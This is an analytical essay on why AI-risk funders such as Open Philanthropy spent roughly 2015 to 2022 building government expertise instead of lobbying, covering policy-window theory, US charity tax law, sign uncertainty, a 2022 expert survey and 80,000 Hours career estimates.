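# Building government expertise instead of lobbying in early AI governance strategy

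## What the strategy was and the setting it came from

Between about 2015 and 2022, most people who worried about the long-run dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the donors who shared their worry, funded think tanks, university centres, fellowships and career advice instead of campaigning for AI laws. This was capacity-building, which means spending on people, institutions, knowledge and credibility that can be used later, rather than on winning a particular policy now. The donors expected governments to start acting on AI eventually, and they wanted officials to have well-informed people to consult by then, or ideally to have already hired them.

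### Who worried, and who paid

Much of the worry came from effective altruism, a movement that took its name around 2011 and whose members try to work out how a given dollar or hour of work can do the most good. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* noted in March 2019 that global health is probably the cause most associated with the movement, because donors can fairly easily measure their effect on people's lives. Many effective altruists also believe in longtermism, the view that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and that there could be so many of them that protecting their future is among the most important things anyone can do. On this view, a small chance of preventing a catastrophe that would keep those generations from existing can outweigh a certain benefit now. This reasoning led the movement to take up AI as a cause, alongside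 engineered pandemics.

The main funder was Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked as something like outsourced staff for Good Ventures. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it was advising many donors by then, but outsiders still took it for an arm of one foundation, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By its own count, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes by that date (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

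Open Philanthropy made AI a priority early. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, announced the decision in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) focused on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy put the chance of its arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. The organisation chose causes by importance, neglect by other donors and tractability (whether money could make a difference). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglect and only reasonable on tractability. Dewey (2017), the programme officer for AI, distinguished two dangers in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Misalignment risk is that AI systems will not reliably do what people want.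 Strategic risk comes from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond as such systems appear, which made the concern political as well as technical.

Only a few academics worked on any of this. One was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a standard AI textbook, who feared very capable machines whose aims did not match human values. In September 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Open Philanthropy had paid for a new research centre around Russell's interests. By March 2019 the funder had given over $110 million to work on AI risk, including a single $55 million grant to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre that advises policymakers. For comparison, it had given more than $327 million to global health and development.

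### How little governments were doing

Governments in these years had AI policies, but most concerned economic growth and international rivalry. The US National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, coordinated federal AI research. On chips, the first Trump administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms such as Huawei (80,000 Hours, *The US AI policy landscape*). The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. None of these measures required developers to test powerful general-purpose models for catastrophic risks.

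Politicians had little reason to go further, because the harms in question lay beyond the next election. Inside Philanthropy described policymakers as struggling even to grasp what the threats might look like. But Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said the funder had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." over the previous couple of years. He was defending a grant the funder had just made, so his remark is weak evidence of how much advice Washington wanted, though it is good evidence of what the funder thought it was paying for.

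### The strategy by contrast

Open Philanthropy had a short theory of change, meaning the steps by which its funding was supposed to produce the results it wanted. In 2019, Muehlhauser said roughly that funding very good people in the field would probably make things go better than not funding them. Looking back in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that the strategy was this modest because the field was so young that there were few obvious things to do, and the funder could not tell whether a given regulation would reduce the danger or add to it. So it backed academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a good deal of freedom. Many of the grantees disagreed with one another about what the risks were.

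The money paid for advisers, analysis and training. A fellowship such as Horizon pays for someone who understands AI to work in a congressional office or a federal agency. The analysis was of the sort CSET publishes on the security effects of new technology. The training was for future staff and included support for graduate students who wanted careers in AI governance (the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI).

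Lobbying, by contrast, means trying to persuade lawmakers or officials to adopt or reject a specific law or rule, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did in 2024 when it pressed for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Advocacy is the wider effort to win support for a policy. It includes public campaigns such as the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Election spending is a third activity, and a conspicuous exception to the strategy came in 2022, when a political action committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a former AI governance researcher running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn, who campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics, lost the primary.

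### Policy windows

The best-known argument for spending years on people and papers before there is any law to influence comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how the US federal government takes up issues. His 1984 book describes three streams that run mostly independently. The first is problems, which are conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. The second is proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise whether or not anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which the three can meet. Accounts differ on whether all three must do so. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* puts the minimum at two, while Cairney (2018), in *Three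 habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares a window to a space launch, which goes ahead only if every condition is right.

The case for preparing early is that attention jumps from one issue to another within weeks, while a proposal for major change takes years, sometimes decades, to become workable and to "soften". Kingdon uses that word for the slow process by which people in a policy network modify an idea and get used to it. Cairney quotes Kingdon's point that when the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Officials therefore turn to proposals that already exist.

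80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement, applies the same reasoning to people. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat industry. Neither period is long enough for a newcomer to earn the trust of a senator's office. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had spent years working on biosecurity became advisers on major decisions almost overnight. The charity advises people to build the same kind of experience in AI before a comparable moment arrives.

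However, Kingdon's account supports preparing early more than it supports staying out of the argument. The people waiting for a policy window in his account are advocates, each with a solution ready, and softening is itself slow, quiet persuasion. A research centre with able staff but no settled proposal could miss the window. But Cairney also finds that policymakers in a window often choose a vague answer to a badly defined problem, which leaves the details to whoever carries it out. This supports having people inside the agencies.

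Cairney complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's model superficially, and the original evidence for it came from one political system in one era. In smaller systems, one determined person can sometimes bring the streams together, whereas the federal players Kingdon studied could only wait for a window to open. One study of Canada found that elections were the most frequent source of windows, so at least some windows open on a known date. But a donor in 2016 could not have used the model to predict when the window for AI would open.

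### What tax law lets a charity do

American tax law also gives donors a reason to prefer research. 501(c)(3) organisations, which include charities, foundations and most think tanks, can receive tax-deductible gifts. In return, they may not make lobbying a substantial part of their work or take part in election campaigns at all (Chung 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisations may lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose, and may campaign so long as that is not their main activity, but their donors generally get no deduction. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1983, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise charities' lobbying and had not silenced them.

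"Substantial" is vague, but most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. Under the scale in *Measuring lobbying activity*, published by the IRS, the federal tax agency, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. The limit rises to $650,000 at $10 million and is capped at $1 million for charities that spend more than $17 million. Any lobbying spending over the limit is taxed at 25%. These are not tiny sums for a think tank, yet fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the scale, according to a 2012 estimate that Chung cites. The rest face a test with no clear line and penalties that include losing their tax exemption, so a cautious director has reason to stay well below anything that might count as substantial.

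Private foundations, which get their money from a few sources, face stricter rules. They cannot use the scale, and they generally owe a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, plus a further 100% if they fail to correct it in time. A foundation that spends $1 million on lobbying would therefore owe at least $200,000 in tax, which it would not owe on a $1 million study. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists its main grantmaking body as a private foundation.

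The law restricts research less than many people assume. A study may reach a firm conclusion and still count as nonpartisan analysis if it sets out the facts fully and fairly. The IRS gives the example of a foundation's report on pesticides that weighs both sides and then calls for prompt legislation. A foundation may also give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. Many foundation executives wrongly believed that such grants were illegal, according to an advocacy group quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Reaffirms Grants to Charities That Lobby*.

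Tax law cannot fully explain the strategy, because the main funder, Open Philanthropy, had organized itself to get around the problem. It gave up a tax benefit by setting itself up as a limited liability company, partly so that its staff could investigate and recommend gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. It later had its own 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists among the bodies that award its grants. It could have paid for large-scale lobbying, at some cost in tax, but it had doubts about which policies to lobby for, and those doubts explain more of the strategy than tax law does.

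Suppose a think tank researcher, whose salary a foundation pays, tells a congressional committee that the Commerce Department should require a licence for selling a certain kind of chip to China. This is lobbying in the ordinary sense, because the researcher is trying to get a specific rule adopted, but it usually isn't lobbying for tax purposes. If the committee asked for the advice in writing and in its own name, and all its members can see the reply, the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* treats the testimony as technical assistance, which can include opinions directly related to the request. Making the same case to Commerce Department officials also falls outside the tax definition because, as Chung explains, contact with executive agencies counts only when it concerns legislation. But the researcher would be lobbying under that definition by writing uninvited to senators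 to urge them to vote for a bill that would impose the same licence.

It makes sense to classify the grant separately from the testimony. The grant that trained and employed the researcher was capacity-building, and the testimony is one of the uses the funder hoped someone would make of it. The exemption for agency rules also matters in practice, because the Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence.

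### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Open Philanthropy begins funding work on AI safety.
- **May 2016:** Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI and announces that AI risk will be a major priority.
- **June 2017:** Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- **Early 2019:** Georgetown University launches CSET.
- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.
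- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announces its AI Safety Institute.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- **August 2025:** AI investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a political action committee.
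- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier AI.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China, and signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **February 2026:** The AI company Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that favours AI safety legislation.

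## Why funders put expertise before policy demands

The argument for paying for expertise first was roughly that governments would someday make very important decisions about AI, but nobody yet knew which policies would help. People who understood AI and had earned officials' trust would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right, so donors should pay for them now and back particular policies later.

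Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants by 2020, set out much of this argument that year in the organization's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, added an account of what research is for. The argument is informal, and some steps are much stronger than others.

### Would governments decide much?

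Muehlhauser's precedent was the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle nuclear weapons. The programme drew on a study that two foundations had paid for. Muehlhauser cited the programme only as an example of how much a government programme can achieve.

Dafoe (2020) explained in *AI Governance* that whether AI gives governments a similar role depends on how one expects it to arrive. If one developer quickly builds a machine far more capable than any human, the few groups that might build it matter most, and it is useful to help them be careful. But AI might instead spread through the economy as steam power and electricity did, and it could then cause great harm with nobody in particular at fault. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl and the blitzkrieg, and it's hard to name a person or company who could have prevented either. Cheap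 surveillance or a shift in military power could do comparable damage, and existing institutions would have much more influence over the outcome than in the first scenario.

Dafoe gave weight to both pictures, and to a third in which many different AI systems interact, so he wanted people who knew about nuclear deterrence, competition law and many other subjects. Someone confident of the first picture who expected it soon would have had less reason to pay for fellowships in Washington.

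### Sign uncertainty

An intermediate goal is an aim, such as a law or a technical standard, that people pursue because it should improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI. In 2020 Muehlhauser could identify very few goals that would clearly improve it. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. Faster AI progress might bring growth that reduces political conflict over how wealth is divided, but it might also leave too little time to test the systems and work out how to govern them.

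This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. It is worse than doubting whether a campaign can succeed, because success itself may do harm.

A footnote in the Open Philanthropy post works out what this costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

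(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units

Each expected unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each dollar now buys half as much expected benefit. The effect is the same as cutting the chance of success from 40% to 20% with no risk of harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the grant would be worth nothing on average.

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for a few very large successes. This approach works less well when some failures do damage instead of having no effect. The funder also wanted a minimum expected benefit per dollar, so doubling a goal's cost could rule it out. Muehlhauser had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants to engineers working on alignment.

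As he said, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it doesn't show that policy campaigns are bad value. A campaign with a 20% chance of backfiring could still be a better use of money than a fellowship that probably changes nothing, but nobody had reliable numbers for real policies.

The numbers are hard to get partly because the same policy can help one overall plan and hurt another. Michael Aird, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave an example in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions probably help if the best hope is for the United States and its allies to police dangerous AI projects, because they keep more of the capability in those countries. But they probably hurt if the best hope is an international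 agreement that includes China, because they raise tension, though they might also give Washington something to bargain with. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues likewise find in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy objectives depend greatly on one's larger view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI.

Open Philanthropy did back a few goals. It funded research and advocacy aimed at finding ways to gain high confidence that an advanced AI system is safe, and at making people aware of how hard that is. It also supported research into which other goals were worth pursuing. The 2020 post lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least somewhat related to AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Most went to universities, think tanks and other research groups.

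### What research is for

Dafoe approached the question of what to fund by starting with the important decisions about AI that people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state will eventually make. In his asset-decision model, research does good by supplying assets that help these people decide well. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers and the credibility and connections that get them a hearing.

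He used the term "product model" for judging research mainly by its written answer. This suits vaccine research, where the problem is well defined and everyone knows what a solution would look like. He thought it badly undervalued work on AI governance, and guessed that perhaps 80% of that work's value came from the researchers' growing competence, their standing, their contacts, and the junior people they trained and placed in jobs. He called this way of valuing research the field-building model. He thought the written product made up a larger share of the value of technical AI safety research, though still less than half.

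A think tank might pay a young economist for two years to write a report on the supply of computer chips. If no official uses the report, the grant has failed on the product model, but it may still have succeeded on the field-building model. The economist may now be one of the few people in Washington who can explain the subject to a senator, whether the senator is considering tightening a rule or scrapping it.

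The 80% is one person's guess, and that person ran a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The estimate also makes the strategy hard to prove wrong, since a centre whose reports nobody reads can still say that its value lies in its people. Dafoe's advice partly guards against this. He thought researchers should still aim to write good papers, because that is how they gain skill and reputation. Governments treat basic science similarly, awarding grants on the merits of the research and justifying the budget by the trained people and new businesses it produces.

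Dafoe's longest example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that they would need some form of global control. But when governments took up the problem in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things nobody could have planned for decades ahead, such as disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage and the temperaments of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

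Dafoe concluded that a blueprint for controlling AI, written many years in advance, was almost certain to fail. He thought experts should instead be on hand when the time comes, ready to adapt what they know and trusted by the people in power. The history supports his view of blueprints but is less encouraging about experts, because the 1946 effort failed even though some of the best in the world were on hand.

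Dafoe didn't expect the balance to stay at 80%. The product model fits better as particular problems become clear and urgent and need a written solution. In the extreme case, somebody has to draft the constitution of a new institution, and then the text matters a great deal, though the drafters' experience still matters too.

### Can expertise do harm as well?

The argument depends on expertise being safer to fund than policy, which was itself disputed. The next year, in the comments on a post giving his own views, Muehlhauser acknowledged that experienced people in the field disagreed even about goals like making government generally smarter about AI. Some thought it wouldn't matter much, and others evidently thought it might do harm (Muehlhauser 2021, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*).

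Aird told Hear This Idea that he worried about drawing the attention of governments, or of very successful entrepreneurs, who hadn't yet thought much about powerful AI and could make big moves once they had. An official who learns how much is at stake may decide to regulate AI or to build it first. Recruitment can also go wrong, and Aird's example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom efforts to grow the effective altruism movement had helped to bring in, and whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

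Expertise also loses value with time. Technical knowledge goes out of date, and a reputation earned with one party's officials may be worth little after an election. The claim that people keep their value whichever policy proves right is therefore too strong. But they probably keep more of it than a campaign for one bill does, because an adviser who turns out to be wrong about a policy can change position the next day, while Congress rarely repeals a law that quickly.

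### "AI crunch time"

Following this reasoning, Muehlhauser suggested that since nobody knew which policies to push, people should choose jobs partly for career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that would let them take more influential jobs later. One good option was to spend many years building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", while continuing to study the problem. People with that credibility could help carry out good ideas once the field had some. They would also have learned from the inside what constrains a government or a company, which might help the field find those ideas.

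He wanted them to be ready for what he called "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if such a period comes before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. Technology and national security officials, especially in the United States and China, would make many of the key decisions, along with AI companies that have very large computing resources. A few chip firms might also matter. He gave these as guesses and declined to argue for them.

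The range is very wide for career advice. A student who graduated at 22 in 2021 would be 26 at the early end and 61 at the late end. Decades of service make sense for most of that range, but at the early end the graduate would still be fairly junior. Muehlhauser also noted that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time. A policy window could open years earlier.

### Was the goal-setting impossible, or had nobody tried?

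Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field, and that they agreed on very little. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. They might have agreed less than a few years before, possibly because there were more of them. Several people, himself included, had tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing, but he wasn't sure they had made much progress.

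A commenter with the username weeatquince, who had experience helping governments make long-term decisions, found this surprising. In a reply on 17 July 2021, also in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, weeatquince argued that almost nobody had tried to do the work, and that it was probably quite doable. If people had seriously tried, there would have been some sign of the usual first steps, such as a list of plausible goals, a set of scenarios or an exercise in finding consensus, but there was very little. People at several research centres had told weeatquince that working out policies was a bottleneck, or a job for some other organisation. Weeatquince had found it fairly easy to come up with goals that looked good for the long run, such as making sure that key officials are well equipped to make decisions at critical moments, and that lines of responsibility are clear when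 armed forces buy AI.

Muehlhauser answered two days later. He agreed that there was never much of this work going on at any one time, but said people had done a fair amount in private over the years. He said it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions.

Weeatquince seems to have had the stronger argument. A modest amount of unpublished work that failed to persuade its readers is weak evidence that the problem is intractable, because outsiders can't check or improve work they never see. Muehlhauser's other explanation was that hardly anyone could do the work. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the right skills for AI governance. It was also hard to define projects that researchers without that outlook could usefully take on. But a shortage of people is a reason to recruit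 some specifically for this job, and it doesn't show that they would fail.

Later events also support weeatquince's view. In 2023 Aird told Hear This Idea that his team was collecting concrete policy ideas for the US government in a single database. He thought the field had been too small for anyone to have got round to it before.

The objection was narrower than it may sound, since Weeatquince's own example of a good goal, equipping officials well, is capacity-building. The call to move staff from research into advocacy came from later critics.

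### The 2022 survey

Open Philanthropy did commission the sort of exercise that weeatquince had found missing. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA [Aird's username] and MaxRa, 2023) reports that in October and November 2022 Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 replied. Respondents rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, how they would feel if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year for at least five years on each of 53 possible goals.

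They agreed more than Muehlhauser's account would have led one to expect. Aird told Hear This Idea that these were among the goals they liked best:

- better security and monitoring of very large clusters of AI chips
- more government spending on security features in the chips themselves
- getting staff at leading AI companies to take the dangers seriously
- better coordination among those companies
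- a lower chance of war between great powers

They disliked some goals too, such as more government spending on AI research in general.

Aird recalled, with slight uncertainty, that the standard deviation of the scores averaged about 1.3 points. If the answers to a question followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of them would fall within 1.3 points of the average. Most answers for a goal that averaged +1 would then range from roughly neutral to moderately excited, so people would mainly differ over how good it was. If a goal averaged zero, the same spread would mean that many respondents disagreed over whether it would do good or harm. Respondents also rated how likely more research or debate was to change their minds, and their average answer was around the middle of the scale.

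Aird took the results as a mandate to act on some goals, after checking with a few colleagues. He thought that over the previous couple of years people had put a little too much weight on how hard it was to know what to do. But he said that every goal on the list had significant plausible risks, and that respondents were picturing a careful funder. They might have been less happy with just anyone pursuing the same goals.

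The survey can't show whether the funders were right to put expertise first, because it left that option out. Rethink Priorities deliberately excluded goals such as building a larger and better-connected field, which Aird considered so obviously important that there was less need to ask about them. Rethink Priorities had also picked people who already shared much of Open Philanthropy's outlook, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other technology policy experts would have thought.

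The survey's results were also slow to reach outsiders. When Michael Aird and MaxRa announced the survey in March 2023, readers had to request access to a folder to see even a summary of the results. Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link that July, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had hit its limit on individual users.

Experts agreed far more readily about what companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 experts on 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and all but one of the practices had majority support. About 98% agreed that these companies should assess a system's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit their models. But agreeing that a company should be careful is easier than predicting what a law will do once other companies and countries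 respond to it.

### What waiting is worth

A small example shows when it is better to put off choosing a policy. The odds come from Muehlhauser's footnote, and the rest is invented.

Suppose a donor is considering a bill that has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of making no difference. Backing it today is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units on average. If the donor instead pays researchers who find out which outcome is true before Congress is ready to act, the donor can back the bill only if it is good. That is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units on average, twice as much.

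But Congress may be ready to act before the research produces an answer. A donor who has paid only for research then has nothing to offer and gets nothing. If *r* is the chance that the answer comes before the policy window, research alone is worth 40*r*, which beats committing today only when *r* is above one half. The donor could also pay for the research and keep a draft bill ready, to use on a best guess if the window opens early. That is worth 40*r* + 20(1 − *r*).

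| Plan | Answer comes first | Window opens first | Average if *r* = 80% | Average if *r* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the bill today | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Research only | 40 | 0 | 32 | 12 |
| Research, with a draft ready | 40 | 20 | 36 | 26 |

The last plan comes out ahead in both cases, partly because the example leaves out the staff needed for drafting. A bill that nobody has argued for in public may also be far from ready, even if the text exists. Some goals need years of preparation that money can't replace at the last minute. Aird told Hear This Idea that treaties were like this, while companies could change their habits faster. He wanted some people to start on treaties straight away, knowing that the work might be wasted. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends something similar to the last row for governments, avoiding overregulation of AI in the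 short term and strengthening government in the meantime.

There is also a reason to doubt that *r* was high. Muehlhauser expected clarity to come partly from research and partly from watching how AI developed. But events that teach people what advanced AI is like often also make politicians pay attention, as ChatGPT's release did. If the answer and the political opportunity to act on it tend to arrive together, a donor who has waited for the answer has little time left to draft proposals.

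In spring 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured government support for American chip-making and AI research. A year later he weakly expected such support to do more harm than good, partly because it would probably speed up AI development, though he said more analysis could change his mind again (Muehlhauser 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*). A donor who had campaigned for this support on his advice would have had reason to regret it within a year.

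The same post, from April 2023, also shows the downside of waiting. Five months after the release of ChatGPT, it listed 12 policies that Muehlhauser now thought would probably help. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, outside testing, and security features on chips, which the survey's respondents had also liked. Experts had begun to draft details for most of the policies, but as far as he knew, none was ready for the government to implement.

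## The advice to build careers in government

Two years before Muehlhauser advised people to spend years building credibility, 80,000 Hours was giving its readers similar advice. Niel Bowerman, whom the charity had hired as its specialist on AI policy careers, argued in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019) that a significant number of Americans should prepare for government jobs that bear on advanced AI. The article came out in January 2019. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), is a revision from July 2023.

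Bowerman talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and various outside advisers and researchers. Muehlhauser and Dafoe are among the people thanked in the notes, and Open Philanthropy was the charity's largest funder. The article is therefore better read as the funders' own reasoning, written for someone choosing a career, than as an independent assessment of that reasoning.

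Part of the original can be compared with the 2023 revision because 80,000 Hours posted a summary in 2019. In 2019 the charity wrote that there was "a chance" that someone on this path would have little social impact, which it changed to "a significant chance" in 2023. In 2019 it also saw room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. By 2023 it saw only "potentially" room for hundreds, but it had dropped the words "one day". So the charity had become a little less sure of the odds and expected the work to matter sooner. The detailed estimates below come from the 2023 text, since the 2019 summary gives no number more exact than "hundreds".

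Another of the charity's career reviews, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), was more explicit about leaving lobbying for later. It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because it is easy to make things worse by accident.

### Four reasons

The first reason was that the US government would probably play a key role in how people build and use advanced AI. It can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require companies to prioritize its contracts. Its annual budget of about $6.4 trillion roughly equaled the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. This reason has held up best, as the chip controls of 2022 and the executive order of 2023 show.

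Second, individual officials can do a lot of good. Elected politicians are generalists who rely on specialists for both priorities and details. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours asked could describe a large positive effect of their work, such as saving Americans hundreds of millions of dollars. The charity had not been able to vet these stories, and people are not the best judges of their own importance. The employees also said they had more often done good by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one. This partly answers the problem of sign uncertainty, because an official can often recognise a plainly bad clause without knowing which law would make AI safe.

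The third reason was the government's shortage of AI expertise, which speakers had complained about at every conference on national security and technology that the charity's staff had attended. Much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers, but the government also seemed to need people who understood both policy and the technology.

Finally, government was already a good career for someone who wanted to do good. A person who never worked on AI policy could still work on pandemics or on preventing war between great powers, or leave with a respected CV. The rest of the argument depends on these alternatives, because the charity expected most people to fail at the main aim.

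### Twenty posts and 200 people

The charity thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood the issues around advanced AI, because at least that many senior offices were likely to be involved. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, 200 people would need to start careers in government for about 20 to reach one.

Both inputs are guesses, and halving the second to a 5% chance doubles the number of entrants needed to 400. The calculation also counts people who reach a senior post at any point in their careers, but a policy window requires all 20 to be in office at the same time. If a successful entrant spends a quarter of a career in such posts, keeping 20 people in office at any moment takes 20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = 800 entrants at the original 10% chance.

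80,000 Hours offered a second estimate, for the Senior Executive Service (SES), the roughly 7,000 top managers just below the president's political appointees. It used what it called a very simplistic model, which assumed that only employees in Washington are promoted to the SES. In that model, the average Washington employee spends 6% of their career in the SES. Nobody spends a whole career at that level, so the chance of ever reaching it must be higher than 6%.

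The article's own headcounts suggest an average below 6%. If the workforce is stable, the average share of a Washington career spent in the SES should roughly equal the share of Washington staff who are in it, which is about 2% (7,000 out of 370,000). An average of 6% would require a pool of about 117,000, which might be right if most staff are never in the running for promotion. If we again assume that people who reach the SES spend a quarter of their careers there, an average of 6% means that 24% of people reach it, and an average of 2% means that 8% do.

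Even the lower figure is close to the 10% in the first estimate, but the two measure different things, since most SES managers have nothing to do with AI. However, the charity's readers were unusually well qualified. The charity had earlier estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who ran for Congress had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning. It had no such data for the SES, only the common belief in Washington that these graduates do better.

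### How much money does an official control?

To show how much influence a senior official might have, 80,000 Hours divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level. Discretionary spending excludes interest on the debt and programmes such as Medicare and Social Security. *Why bother*, from the federal personnel agency OPM, puts these excluded items at about $5 trillion of a $7 trillion total. The 80,000 Hours text gives the discretionary budget as $1.2 trillion, but the published figures don't match it.

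| Group | People | Published figure, per person | $1.7 trillion ÷ people | $1.2 trillion ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $739,000 | $522,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $425 million | $300 million |

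According to a footnote, the budget was $1.2 trillion when the article first appeared and had risen to $1.7 trillion by 2022. The mismatch evidently arose because someone recalculated the table but left the old total in the sentence above it.

The method is a bigger problem than the error. Each row divides up the whole budget again, so the $425 million assigned to a political appointee is counted again in the figures for everyone below. The charity acknowledged this and called the figures something like an upper bound. The figures mainly reflect the size of the federal government and have little to do with AI, where an official's power often comes from writing rules. Deciding which chips need an export licence, for example, costs the government very little.

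The charity's argument about competition was stronger. Everyone would like more money, so people who plan to give their earnings away face stiff competition for well-paid jobs. Far fewer people badly want to influence a federal budget, so an equally talented person should achieve more there.

### The objections, and how they have fared

80,000 Hours gave arguments against its own advice. It thought the median person working on AI policy would have little effect. This follows from its estimate that only 10% of entrants, or 20 out of 200, would reach a senior role. Even those 20 would have much effect only if AI posed large risks or offered large benefits, coordination between countries and companies was hard but possible, and there were critical junctures, moments when a decision commits the world to one path for a long time. The charity gave the Industrial Revolution as a possible example,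 but thought a clever and motivated person alive then would have struggled to improve its long-run results.

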